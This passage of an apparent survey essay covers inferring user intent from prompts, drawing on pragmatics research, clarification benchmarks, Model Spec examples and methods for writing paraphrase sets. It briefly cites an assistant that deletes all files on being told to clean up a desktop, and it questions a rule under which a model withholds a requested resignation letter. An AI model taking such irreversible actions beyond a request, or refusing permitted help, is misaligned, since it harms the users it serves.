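The successful version also allowed the goal to change along the way. A version with one fixed goal reached only 0.82 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second. Similarly, a reader who gives every earlier turn of a long conversation full weight will probably be slow to notice that the user has moved on to something else.

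Goals are much easier to infer from mazes than from prompts, though. The experimenters marked the possible goals on the screen, and anyone could see which path was shorter. To treat typing as a planned action, we have to define what makes one sentence a better choice than another.

The Rational Speech Acts model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, does this by assuming that speakers choose words with a listener in mind. Suppose a passenger tells a lost-luggage clerk, "Mine's the black one." There are three unclaimed bags: a black suitcase, a black rucksack and a red suitcase. The model has three steps:

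1. A literal listener, $L_0$, rules out whatever the words are false of. "Black" leaves the black suitcase and the black rucksack at 1/2 each.
2. A speaker, *S*, prefers words that would lead this listener to the right bag. For bag *m* and word *u*, $S(u \mid m) \propto e^{\alpha[\log L_0(m \mid u) - \text{cost}(u)]}$, where $\alpha$ measures how strongly the speaker prefers helpful words.
3. The real listener applies Bayes' rule, using *S* as the likelihood.

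If $\alpha = 1$, costs are ignored and the passenger can use one descriptive word, the owner of the black suitcase says "black" half the time, because "black" and "suitcase" each fit two bags. The owner of the rucksack says "black" only a third of the time, because "rucksack" fits just one bag. If the bags are equally likely to start with, the clerk who hears "black" should give the black suitcase a probability of 0.60 and the rucksack 0.40. Since "black" is equally true of both, the difference comes entirely from the rucksack owner having a more specific word available.

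Giulianelli suggests that software could use the same model to choose its words, and counts a description as successful if the listener's most probable guess is right. By that standard, the black suitcase's owner has described it successfully, even though the clerk is far from certain.

By similar reasoning, a request for a "shortcut" is weak evidence of an injury, because an injured traveller could have asked for a step-free route. But this inference assumes that the traveller knows the phrase "step-free". A reader who assumes this of everyone will misread people with a smaller vocabulary, including many second-language speakers.

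Research on dialogue had combined planning with language decades earlier. *Analyzing Intention in Utterances* (Allen and Perrault, 1980) described a program that acted as the clerk at a railway information desk. A good clerk who is asked when the Montreal train leaves gives both the time and the gate. The program assumed that patrons had come either to board a train or to meet one. It worked forwards from the question (this person wants the departure time, and people need that to board) and backwards from each of the two expected plans until the chains of inference met. It scored the candidate plans as it went, giving lower scores to those with pointless steps, such as bringing about something that was already true.

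Once the program had inferred the patron's plan, it looked for obstacles, meaning things the patron needed to carry it out but apparently lacked. Someone boarding the Montreal train has to find it, so the reply should include the gate. The method also handles fragments. "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" has no verb or request, but people at this station board trains *to* Windsor, so the answer is the gate number.

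The scores are used roughly like posterior probabilities, although they are only heuristic. The method was practical because the list of plans was very short. "Board a train" and "meet a train" cover most enquiries at a railway desk, but there is no comparable list for a general-purpose chatbot.

### How shopkeepers answered the telephone

If people infer the plan behind a question, they should often volunteer extra information that fits the plan. Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, tested this by having a young woman telephone 950 merchants around San Francisco. She called each merchant once, asked one ordinary question, and wrote down the reply.

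In the first of five experiments, she called 150 small shops to find out when they closed. She asked 30 of them, "Do you close before seven tonight?" A yes or no fully answers that question, but only 13% of the merchants stopped there. Another 57% answered and then gave the closing time, and 27% gave the time without saying yes or no. When she asked "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?", 97% gave the time and none said yes first.

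Unusual wording made people take the literal question more seriously. Bank clerks who heard "Can you tell me what the interest is on your regular savings account?" said yes before or instead of giving the rate 16% of the time. When the question began "Are you able to tell me", which means the same thing but is less common as a request, they did so 34% of the time. The caller hadn't used the usual phrase, so perhaps she really doubted that the clerk could tell her.

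Another experiment kept the question the same and changed the apparent reason for it. The caller asked 100 liquor merchants, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" (A fifth is a bottle of about 750 ml.) She first told half of them that she wanted to buy some bourbon and the other half that she had $5 to spend. In the first group 48% explicitly answered yes or no, compared with 66% in the second. That makes sense, since someone with only $5 mainly needs to know whether that is enough. But the difference is only just statistically significant, and about two thirds of each group gave the price.

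The largest effects came from calls to 200 restaurants in which the caller varied the words for a credit card. The table covers the restaurants that could truthfully say yes. The caller asked the last question only when a restaurant had just said it accepted Master Charge or American Express.

| "Do you accept ...?" | Restaurants | Only said yes | Said yes and listed cards | Only listed cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
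| Master Charge cards | 32 | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| American Express cards | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| credit cards | 45 | 44% | 38% | 16% |
| any kinds of credit cards | 39 | 10% | 56% | 33% |
| any other credit cards | 50 | 2% | 8% | 88% |

Clark explains the pattern by what a caller with a given set of cards would sensibly ask. Someone with only a Master Charge card would name it, so "yes" is all they need. Someone who asks about "credit cards" in general probably has all five cards then in use locally, and "yes" is probably enough. Asking about "any kinds" suggests the caller has several cards but not all of them, so she needs the list of accepted cards. On this account, the restaurateurs noticed which phrases the caller could have used but didn't. Frank and Goodman described the same reasoning three decades later in the Rational Speech Acts model.

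A simpler explanation for part of the table is that the word "kinds" may prompt people to name kinds, without any thought about what is in the caller's wallet. Clark recorded what the merchants said, not what they believed the caller wanted. He also thinks many were unsure what the caller wanted and added the list in case it was useful.

Some replies are hard to explain without an inferred goal, though. Of the restaurants that took no credit cards, 38% volunteered that they accepted personal cheques. There were at most 16 such restaurants, so the percentage is rough, but none of the 186 positive replies mentioned cheques. The question didn't mention cheques either, and they were relevant only because the caller presumably wanted to pay for a meal without cash. A few restaurateurs even mentioned that they were closed that night.

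So people answer the goal they infer, at least when that goal is as predictable as it was in these cases. A stranger who calls a restaurant to ask about credit cards is almost certainly thinking of eating there, so in Bayesian terms the merchants had very strong priors about the caller's goal.

### Purposes that no reader can tell apart

Comparing two intents under Bayes' rule removes the sum and leaves the odds between them:

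$$\frac{\Pr(i_1 \mid p, c)}{\Pr(i_2 \mid p, c)} = \frac{\Pr(p \mid i_1, c)}{\Pr(p \mid i_2, c)} \times \frac{\Pr(i_1 \mid c)}{\Pr(i_2 \mid c)}$$

If people with either intent would write the prompt equally often, the first fraction on the right is 1, and reading the prompt doesn't change the odds.

Suppose that of every 200 people who want to meet someone at Terminal B, 199 are meeting friends or relatives and one is a pursuer. If both groups are equally likely to ask for a shortcut, the odds remain 199 to 1 after someone asks. If the same is true of everything they might write in that context, more text will never change the odds, however skilled the reader is. In statistical terms, the purpose is not identifiable from the text. A reader who always guesses "friend" will be right 199 times out of 200, but only because pursuers are rare. That reader will be wrong about every pursuer.

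Small differences in wording can add up. If a pursuer were 1.1 times as likely as someone meeting a friend to write each new message, and each message counted as independent evidence, it would take 56 messages to bring the odds to even, and few conversations about airport terminals last that long. A pursuer who knows what people meeting friends usually write can also copy it, making each message equally likely from either person. Telling the two apart would take evidence from outside the conversation.

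The likelihoods are also hard to learn. In the worked example, the three products add up to 18%, so 18% of all users ask for a shortcut. The total would be the same if each of the three groups asked at a rate of 18%, but then asking would be no evidence of a user's purpose. Someone who has only the chatbot's logs can't tell these cases apart without learning the purposes of at least some users from another source. Annotators' guesses from the same logs cannot fully replace that source, because the annotators are themselves inferring purpose from wording and context.

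Someone who reads a strangely worded prompt has to decide whether the user wants something unusual or typed in a hurry. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind or finished an errand nobody noticed, or she may just be erratic. An observer who assumes a high $\beta$ will look for a goal that explains her path, while one who assumes a low $\beta$ can attribute it to noise.

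### What Peng's theorem assumes

Peng's theorem of irreversible intent loss, derived from the data processing inequality, is a limit of this kind. It assumes that the model has only the prompt, *P*, and its training, *M*, that the prompt omits a detail whose intended value is *v*, and that *P* and *M* together carry almost no information about *v* ($I(v;\, P, M) \approx 0$).

The conclusion is that $I(v;\, g(P,M)) \approx 0$ for every procedure *g* that turns the prompt and training into an output. One such procedure returns *P* and *M* unchanged, and for it the conclusion is identical to the third assumption. The data processing inequality adds only the converse, that if *P* and *M* carry almost no information about *v*, processing them can't add any. The conclusion and the third assumption are therefore equivalent, so the theorem restates what it assumes. The hard question is when the third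 assumption holds, which no theorem about processing can determine.

The formula in the third assumption also doesn't match Peng's verbal definition, which counts a detail as private only if the model can't recover it. Suppose everyone who asks for a competitive analysis wants a formal tone. Because the desired tone never varies, $I(v;\, P, M)$ is zero and the formula counts the tone as private, even though a model that writes formally by default will always get it right. A better formula would use the conditional entropy, $H(v \mid P, M)$, which measures how uncertain the detail remains given the prompt and the training. It is zero for the formal tone and large for a detail on which users are evenly split.

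Peng's experiments with omitted details could also be circular. If "private" means that the model failed to restore a detail, then models fail to restore private details by definition. Peng also had two language models label 210 task-detail combinations by whether the detail could be inferred. These labels don't depend on the experiments' outputs, but they rely on language models to predict what language models can infer.

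Peng draws a useful distinction between *structural* and *fidelity* recovery. A model achieves structural recovery if its answer includes the expected kind of content, such as a target market, and fidelity recovery if that market is the one the user meant. A reply can look complete but get every unstated detail wrong. A language model judge gave 25.7% of Chinese outputs and 58.6% of English ones the top score of 5 for meeting the goal, even though these outputs scored below 0.8 out of 1 for reproducing the intended content.

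Two people rated a sample of 60 outputs and gave the ones in this group an average of only 3.12. Part of the gap between their scores and the judge's comes from selection, because the group contains only outputs that the judge had given its highest score, so the human raters could only match that score or go lower. One of the two raters also knew Peng's framework beforehand, and Peng co-founded a company that develops tools for writing structured prompts. An independent replication would be useful.

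### How well language models infer unstated goals

Recent tests ask language models to make this inference explicitly. *ConsintBench* (2025) tests how well models understand what consumers want, using more than 200,000 online discussions of over 1,400 products. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better on average than general ones. Even the best models available in October 2025 struggled to describe consumers' intents in both depth and breadth. The benchmark also scores how informative an answer is by its variety of vocabulary and richness of meaning, but a mistaken answer can have both.

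Consumer discussions don't record what each person really wanted. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) avoid this problem in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* by constructing the hidden goals themselves. In their motivating example, a user asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

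The test uses 500 artificial planning problems from five domains, such as stacking blocks or scheduling satellites. In each problem, a simulated person has told the system only some of their goals and is mistaken about the starting situation. The language model is given the stated goals, the true situation, the person's mistaken picture of it and the plan the person expects the system to follow, and has to name all the goals. In a blocks problem, for example, the person might want block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's hand, but mention only the first goal.

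This is almost pure inverse planning. If the expected plan includes picking up block 2, and that step doesn't help achieve the stated goal, it probably serves a hidden one. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest of the models tested, found between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the domain. It named all the hidden goals and no others in 15% to 56% of the problems. Gemma-4-26B found 30% to 49% of the hidden goals and named the exact set in 8% to 32% of the problems.

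Those scores are low, but a perfect score may be impossible. A plan changes many facts about the world, and only some of them are goals. If the plan moves block 6 out of the way to reach block 4, block 6 ends up somewhere new, and the plan alone may not show whether the person wanted it there. Sikes and Sreedharan tested only open-weight models of moderate size, which are weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

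The results also changed when a second prompt gave the models the same information and made the same request in slightly different words. Qwen's rate of naming exactly the right hidden goals fell from 45% to 33% on a set of delivery problems and from 15% to 7% on the satellite problems. The models' apparent inability to infer goals may therefore be partly a sensitivity to wording.

None of the models asked a question before answering. Both prompts told them to name the goals in a single reply, so this is weak evidence about what they would do in an ordinary conversation. When Sikes and Sreedharan told the models to ask questions first, the models identified the goals much better in some domains.

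## Answering when several purposes remain possible

Asking first helped the models in Sikes and Sreedharan's test, but answering questions takes time, and someone running for a plane has little of it. A chatbot that is unsure what a user wants can also answer for the most likely purpose, write a reply that serves several purposes, or help with part of the request and decline the rest. Declining is mainly for cases where a full answer could help someone do harm. Usually the user means no harm, and the chatbot only has to work out how to be useful.

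### What a question is worth

Suppose an airport's chatbot receives a message that says only "Terminal B?" Of the people who write this, 70% want directions and 30% want to know where to eat there. Each reply scores from 0 (useless) to 1 (exactly what the user wanted). Directions score 1 with people who want directions and 0.2 with people who want food, who at least learn where the terminal is. A reply that covers both scores 0.75 with everyone, because it is longer and has less on each subject. Asking which they want leads to the right answer but scores 1 − *c*, where *c* is a penalty that includes the user's time and annoyance.

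| Reply | Wants directions (0.7) | Wants food (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give directions | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Cover both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ask first | 1 − *c* | 1 − *c* | 1 − *c* |

Asking is the best of these options when it reduces the expected payoff by less than 0.24. Decision theorists call this figure the expected value of perfect information. It is the difference between the expected payoff if the user's purpose were known and the expected payoff from the chatbot's best guess.

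Asking a clarifying question helps less when the guess is more likely to be right. If the likeliest purpose has probability *p*, guessing is worth 0.2 + 0.8*p*, so asking is better only when *c* is below 0.8(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.95, *c* must be below 0.04. A reply that covers both purposes is better than guessing when *p* is below about 0.69. At *p* = 0.7, the two are worth almost the same, so a small error in estimating *p* could change which is better, but the user would hardly notice the difference.

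These figures apply when the user answers the question clearly. If only half of users do, and the chatbot gives directions to the rest, asking the question gains 0.12 on average instead of 0.24.

The harm a wrong guess would do can matter much more than its probability. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Suppose this mistake scores −10 and a correct guess scores 1. An assistant that is 99% sure the user wants the files gone has an expected score of 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 if it goes ahead, so it should ask first if the penalty for asking is less than 0.11. With the scores from the airport example, 99% confidence would justify a question only if the penalty were less than 0.008.

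When an assistant acts on a user's behalf, a reversible step can serve the same function as a reply that covers several purposes. If a user wants old promotional emails deleted, OpenAI suggests archiving them instead, so that the user can recover any that mattered. OpenAI also warns against asking for too many confirmations. Users who have to approve every trivial action may start approving everything automatically, including actions they should have checked.

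Sometimes asking a clarifying question would reveal too much. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The user may be an adult testing the chatbot or a parent with a child listening, and asking whether a child is present would reveal the truth to the child. OpenAI recommends replying that some people believe in the tooth fairy and some don't. This protects the child's belief, but an adult who wanted a straight answer doesn't get one.

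A chatbot can also answer and ask in the same message. It might give directions to Terminal B and add, "Or are you looking for somewhere to eat?" People who wanted directions can ignore the question. The other 30% need another turn, so the reply is worth about 1 − 0.3*c*, if the unwanted directions only delay them. When *c* is 0.3, this is 0.91, compared with 0.76 for giving directions alone and 0.70 for asking first. Answering first is therefore a good default in conversation, but a bad one for actions that a follow-up question can't undo, such as deleting files.

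OpenAI similarly advises its models to weigh "the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking", and usually to attempt the task while mentioning what else would help. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, OpenAI wants the model to list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to cover a different Rochester. It counts asking "which Rochester?" as a mistake. But when a user asks for the roster of the Giants, the model should ask which team they mean, unless the context suggests an answer. OpenAI counts giving the San Francisco baseball team's roster without that context as a mistake.

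These rulings make sense if most people who ask about Rochester mean the one in New York, while none of the three Giants teams is clearly the most likely meaning. Still, a user could correct a wrong guess about the roster as easily as one about the colleges, so it isn't obvious why OpenAI allows a guess only for Rochester.

OpenAI also prefers a clarifying question when a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband. The general purpose is clear, but the prompt leaves out whether the card should be funny or romantic and what memories the couple share. Writing skill can't supply those memories, and a generic card would be of little use to almost anyone, so asking would help a lot.

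### How often models ask

Language models ask clarifying questions much less often than this reasoning suggests. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant and finds that more than half lacked information needed for a good answer. It then introduces VagueBench, a test that removes information from complete queries so that the experimenters know exactly what is missing.

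For example, a complete query might ask for a summary of an article in five bullet points, focusing on its economic implications. The "intent-vague" version asks the model to "work on" the article but still specifies the five points and the focus. The "fully vague" version is only "Help me work on this article". The test set has 250 complete queries and both vague versions of each, for a total of 750.

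The models could ask questions for up to ten turns before answering. A simulated user with the complete query revealed a missing piece of information only when the model asked about it. Irrelevant or repeated questions got an uninformative reply. Zhang and colleagues measured how often models asked a question in their first reply, how much information each question recovered, and how well the final answer matched what the user wanted.

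The seven models asked for clarification on 0.8% to 8.8% of the intent-vague queries and 1.2% to 10.8% of the fully vague ones. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate on fully vague queries but asked on only 1.6% of the intent-vague ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked on 8.8% of the intent-vague queries and 8.4% of the fully vague ones. Larger models did not consistently ask more often than smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues then tried four ways to make one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more often. The table shows the share of queries for which each version asked a question.

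| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Intent-vague | Fully vague | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With an instruction encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| With extra computation to plan questions | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Trained to imitate the best dialogues | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Zhang and colleagues take the effect of the instruction as evidence that the model's ability to ask good questions was already present but suppressed. The last column makes this less convincing. With the instruction, the model asked questions about complete queries more often than about intent-vague ones. The instruction made questions more frequent but hardly improved the model's detection of missing information, whereas the two trained versions could distinguish vague queries from complete ones.

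DialogGRPO, the new training method, works by comparing possible questions at the same point in a conversation:

1. Another language model, which can see the missing information, proposes several questions.
2. The simulated user answers each one.
3. The method repeats this from the resulting conversations, treating any that have recovered the same information as one state.
4. Each question earns a score based on the information it recovers immediately and on how well the conversations that follow turn out.
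5. Training makes the model more likely to ask questions that scored well compared with the alternatives at that point.

The score for a whole conversation is

$$R = F_1 - \lambda L$$

where $F_1$ measures how well the final answer covers the intended information without adding unsupported assumptions, *L* is the number of turns and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each turn. This penalty does the same job as *c* in the airport example. A developer who sets it higher will get a model that asks less. The method also rewards each question directly for recovering information, which pushes the other way. A rate of 91% therefore partly reflects the price that the experimenters put on a user's time, and Zhang and colleagues recommend adjusting this for each application.

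Training also improved the answers. The $F_1$ score rose from 0.38 to 0.67 on fully vague queries and from 0.49 to 0.64 on intent-vague ones. But it also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete queries, where the trained model seldom asked anything, so something besides the questions must have improved the answers. The gain on intent-vague queries was slightly smaller than the gain on complete ones. The best evidence that asking helped therefore comes from the fully vague queries, where the gain was nearly twice that on complete queries.

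Zhang and colleagues count asking as the correct first move for every vague query, which is too strict. If most people who write "Help me work on this article" want a summary, a model could write one and offer to do something else. The test classifies each first reply as either a question or an answer, so a reply that does both can't get full credit. The low rates show that models rarely ask, but they don't measure how often asking would have been worth the user's time.

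The simulated user was also unusually patient. Real people may give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate, so Zhang and colleagues describe their gains as a likely upper bound. The effect of the training carried over only partly to AmbigQA, a different test containing factual questions with more than one possible answer. On the ambiguous questions, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%, and a Gemma model with the same training did so 34.4% of the time.

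### How literally to take a request

Even when a request is clear, a model can read it too literally or too liberally. If a user asks for help with the grammar in a letter, correcting the commas but leaving an obvious spelling mistake is too literal, while changing the letter's argument is too liberal.

OpenAI tells its models to consider the underlying intent and context of an instruction as well as its wording. For example, if a user pastes in only an error message, the model should assume they want an explanation. OpenAI also tells models to assume that users have goals similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being", unless there is reason to think otherwise, which in Bayesian terms is a prior over the user's goals.

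A model can use the purpose it infers to shape its answer, but its actions should stay within what the user asked for. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, OpenAI wants the model to offer advice but never to message the colleague on its own initiative. The user probably wants the dispute to end, but asked only for help in dealing with it.

Knowing how to respond is harder when a request seems to conflict with another of the user's goals. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who is fed up with missing promotions plans to quit the next day and wants help writing a resignation letter. The model knows from earlier conversations that the user is saving for a home and wants a stable income. OpenAI wants the model to raise this before drafting anything, and considers it a mistake to simply write the letter.

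The reminder is reasonable, but withholding the letter is harder to justify. The goal stored in memory may be out of date, because the user may have found another job or decided that the house can wait. A letter with a short reminder above it would serve both purposes, and nothing irreversible happens until the user hands it in. OpenAI says that the model should respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern.

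These rules come from the 27 October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later updates, including one in December 2025 on teenage users and one on 18 August 2026 that covers false premises and models' own limits, among other things. Their summaries of these two updates don't mention changes to the rules on ambiguous requests, though both also included smaller edits.

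Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a similar document, *Claude's Constitution* (21 January 2026). It uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider people's deeper goals, and to think about the range of people who might plausibly have sent a message.

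### One reply for everyone who sends the same words

A model has to treat people who send identical words alike, as with the late traveller and the pursuer, unless it knows something else about them. Its choice of how to answer one of them is therefore a policy for everyone who sends that prompt in that context, which is why the range of likely senders matters.

Imagine that 1,000 people send a prompt and ten of them mean harm. Let *b* be the benefit of the answer to each of the other 990, *H* the harm that a malicious sender does if they succeed, and *a* the amount by which the answer raises their chance of succeeding. The net value of answering is

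$$990\,b - 10\,aH$$

Suppose *b* is 1 and *H* is 10,000. Directions to Terminal B add very little to a pursuer's chances, because the overhead signs show the same route. If *a* is 0.001, the expected harm is 10 per pursuer, or 100 in all. The benefit to everyone else is 990, so the chatbot should give directions.

Now suppose that a different prompt calls for information that is hard to find elsewhere, and that *a* is 0.05. The expected harm rises to 500 for each malicious sender, or 5,000 in all. The share of malicious senders is still 1%, but a full answer now does more harm than good. The chatbot may be able to leave out the most dangerous details and still help most people. Suppose that a partial answer is worth 0.8 to each harmless sender and reduces *a* to 0.005:

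| Reply | Benefit to 990 people | Expected harm from ten people | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 990 | 5,000 | −4,010 |
| Leave out the riskiest details | 792 | 500 | 292 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but a rough estimate can be enough. If the expected harm per malicious sender is 10 times the benefit per benign sender, a full answer is worth giving as long as fewer than about one sender in 11 is malicious. If the harm is 500 times the benefit, the limit is about one in 500. A developer only has to judge whether the real share is above or below the limit. Adding up benefits and harms this way is also a moral choice, since some people would not accept a grave injury to one person in exchange for small conveniences for many.

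Only the help that the answer adds counts in the calculation, however bad the sender's plans are. For this reason, OpenAI lets its models translate or summarise some material that they would refuse to write. A translation gives little dangerous help to a user who already has the text and could translate it with other tools.

A policy can also change who sends a prompt. OpenAI wants its models to refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but to tell a shop owner which common methods to look out for. A thief who learns this can pretend to own a shop. OpenAI accepts that risk because the answer leaves out detailed instructions, and because withholding all knowledge that could be misused would be impractical. The calculation of whether a policy is worthwhile has to include the people who will lie about their purpose because of it.

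OpenAI sets a different limit for political persuasion. If a 41-year-old father who is thinking of voting for a candidate asks the model to change his mind, OpenAI wants it to give him relevant information and general arguments for the other side, but not persuasion tailored to him. Someone who wanted to manipulate such a voter could pose as him and send the same prompt, so even a sincere voter gets the less personal answer.

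Asking people what they are planning helps only if people with different purposes answer differently, and a thief has every reason to say "I own a shop". A model cannot verify a stated purpose from text alone. The question would also inconvenience all 990 harmless people and teach the other ten what to say next time. OpenAI forbids its models to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should assume good intentions and help.

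Thinking in terms of policies also favours consistent answers to similar prompts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that models rarely have full information about a user's situation, and that specific written guidance makes their responses to similar prompts vary less. This makes a model more predictable, but consistency helps only when the prompts are similar in relevant ways.

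### Judging the answer instead of the sender

A model that can only comply fully or refuse outright must in effect guess whether the sender is malicious. If it guesses wrong, it either fully helps a malicious person or refuses a harmless one. OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced in 2025, instead judges whether the model's output is safe and encourages the model to be as helpful as it safely can. Such training should favour answers like the partial one in the table.

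OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it had changed the refusal style in the *Model Spec* to match this approach, and predicted "more helpful and transparent model responses around safety boundaries". Under the October version, a model may give a general overview of methamphetamine and its chemistry, but not quantities, temperatures or durations. This holds whatever reason the user gives, so someone writing a history of the drug gets the same answer as someone hoping to make it.

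The approach also lets a model help with a legitimate aim while refusing the method the user proposes. When a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, OpenAI wants the model to refuse to help with the signature but explain how to appeal the insurer's decision. Because the user has stated their purpose, the model can suggest another way to achieve it. If the user had asked only how to copy a signature, the model would have had to guess what else might help.

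Judging a model's outputs makes cover stories less effective and removes the need to guess a purpose that the words may not reveal, but purpose still matters. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, and asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the model to recognise a possible risk of suicide and respond with support. Most people who ask for a hardware shop's address should get it, and the address is harmless in itself, so a check of the output alone would miss the risk.

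Output checks that consider one reply at a time have another weakness. Someone can split a harmful project into steps that each look harmless, and the model may help with every step. Spotting the project requires some inference about what the steps are for. A rule that ignores purpose also removes details that specialists may have good reasons to want, though a model that can't check their credentials can't easily make an exception for them.

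OpenAI's rules still consider intent. In one example, a user wants to build a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume to be sure of buying enough explosives. In another, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of the same size without mentioning plans to build it. The formula is in any geometry textbook, so the calculation adds almost nothing to either user's ability to build a bomb. OpenAI wants the model to give the second user the answer, about 4.2 cubic metres, but refuse the first because helping would implicitly endorse the plan.

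People who want help with something harmful have a reason to invent an innocent purpose, but few people gain anything by inventing a criminal one. Some users will be joking or writing fiction, but a stated plan to build a bomb is much stronger evidence of the user's real purpose than a stated plan to write a history book. So it makes sense for an assistant to withhold some help when a user states a harmful purpose, even where it would not give dangerous help to a user who states a good one.

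The two bomb prompts should get the same number but different replies. A tester who treated one prompt as a rewording of the other would lower the model's score for following its rules.

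## Writing sets of prompts that share a purpose

To measure how much wording alone affects a model's answers, a tester needs prompts that differ in wording but not in purpose. These are hard to write because almost any rewording can cause drift, an unintended change of purpose, by adding or dropping something the user cares about.

Researchers have produced large sets of rewordings by translating prompts, by describing a situation to many people and having each write a prompt for it, by having language models imitate different users, and by splitting one request into several messages. These methods don't all hold the same thing fixed, so the prompts they produce depart from the original purpose in different ways.

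### Translating a prompt and back

Kunievsky and Evans start with questions that call for an estimate, such as how many kilocalories an adult burns in an hour of some activity. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, writes each question with a blank in it and then suggests 12 ways to fill the blank, such as walking, swimming or typing. Each filling counts as a separate intent. The different wordings come from translation:

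1. GPT-4.1 translates the question, blank included, into one randomly chosen language, then into another, then back into English. At least one of the two is Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, because these differ so much from English.
2. GPT-4.1 compares the result with the original and rejects it if the meaning or intent has changed. A separate check rejects it if the speaker or grammatical subject has changed.
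3. From 500 paraphrases of each question, a program picks ten that are as far apart as possible. It measures distance with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning.
4. Each of the ten wordings takes each of the 12 fillings, which makes 120 prompts per question.

Kunievsky and Evans then collected 25 answers to each prompt from each of five models. Their appendix describes 24 questions for each of five domains, or 120 in all, which allows up to 120 × 12 × 10 × 25 × 5 = 1.8 million answers. They report 1,772,492, or 98.5% of that. Models sometimes failed to give 25 usable answers in 125 attempts, which would explain the gap. The main text instead describes 24 questions across the five domains, which would allow at most 360,000 answers, too few to match the reported total.

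Translation is a sensible choice because a translator's job is to change the words and keep the meaning. The instructions also tell GPT-4.1 not to add or remove facts. But some languages leave out things that English requires. Japanese sentences, for example, often have no stated subject, so the translator has to guess whether it is "I", "you" or "the city". The check on speakers and subjects should catch many of these errors, but GPT-4.1 does both the translating and the checking, so it may misread a sentence the same way twice.

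The search for variety makes drift more likely. Suppose 490 of the 500 paraphrases are faithful and ten have drifted. Because the drifted ones have different meanings, their embeddings tend to lie far from the rest, and a program that selects the ten most distant sentences will tend to pick them. A filter that is right 98% of the time could therefore leave a final set with far more than 2% drift. In practice the problem seems to be smaller, since two people who checked a sample of the paraphrases each accepted more than 90%.

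Translation also produces a narrow range of wordings. "What is the quickest way to Terminal B?" may come back as "Which route to Terminal B is fastest?", but it is very unlikely to become a complaint about how far away the terminal is. Translation also won't add typos or slang. Kunievsky and Evans suggest adding typos or paraphrases written by people.

### Describing a situation and letting people ask

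Search engine researchers have long known that one query per topic is unrealistic. For *User Variability and IR System Evaluation* (2015), Bailey, Moffat and colleagues took 180 topics from TREC, a long-running series of search engine tests, and wrote a short "backstory" for each. In one, your city has just adopted a zero-waste policy and you want to know which recycling projects have worked. In another, you learned at a museum in Thailand that the country used to have a different name, and you can't remember the old name. Crowd workers read the backstories and typed the first query they would use.

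Where possible, the writers used pronouns in the final question so that it would be useless as a search query if people copied it. After excluding careless workers' queries, Bailey and colleagues had 7,969 queries, or about 44 per topic. For the recycling backstory, 11 of the 44 were "successful recycling projects", and nearly half occurred only once.

Wording strongly affected the results. When one search system ran all these queries, its scores varied at least as widely as the scores of many different systems did in the original tests. Wording accounted for 53% to 59% of the variation that remained after removing the effects of topic and system. The equivalent figure for the choice of system was 19% to 28%.

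That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it includes nearly 5,000 distinct queries but only about 150 systems, and a factor with thousands of values will account for a lot of random variation. For average precision, one of the four measures, the published figures imply that wording would have accounted for about 21% of the variation by chance alone. Correcting for this lowers its share from 55% to about 43%, which is still more than twice the share for systems.

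The next year, Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2016) published *UQV100*, a larger collection made in the same way. It has backstories for 100 topics and 10,835 queries that 263 crowd workers wrote in response. After spelling correction, 5,764 distinct queries remained, or nearly 58 per topic.

A backstory keeps the user's situation the same, and often the aim behind the request, but not the request itself. Among the workers who read a backstory about recycling, one typed "council website" and two typed "zero waste policy". These three may well have had the same aim as the others but planned to start somewhere different. Their queries belong in the set if the tester groups prompts by aim, but not if the tester groups them by exact request.

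Writing the backstory can also introduce drift. One TREC topic asked for documents about the use of oestrogen by postmenopausal women in Britain. Its backstory mentions a friend in Britain who has started oestrogen treatment, but leaves out "postmenopausal". Workers wrote queries for the backstory, but the scores came from judgements based on the original topic. For UQV100, judges rated documents against the backstories instead, so any omission applied to both the judges and the query writers.

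Even correcting spelling involves some guesswork. In the 2015 study, "cheapskate bay" became "chesapeake bay", which is surely right. But "calgary provicence" became "calgary providence" because a major search engine suggested it, although "province" would have suited the topic better. Anyone testing how a chatbot responds to real users should probably keep the errors, since chatbots receive them uncorrected. They should also ask workers for a full opening message, because search queries average about five or six words and leave out much of what people would tell a chatbot.

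### Having a model write as someone else

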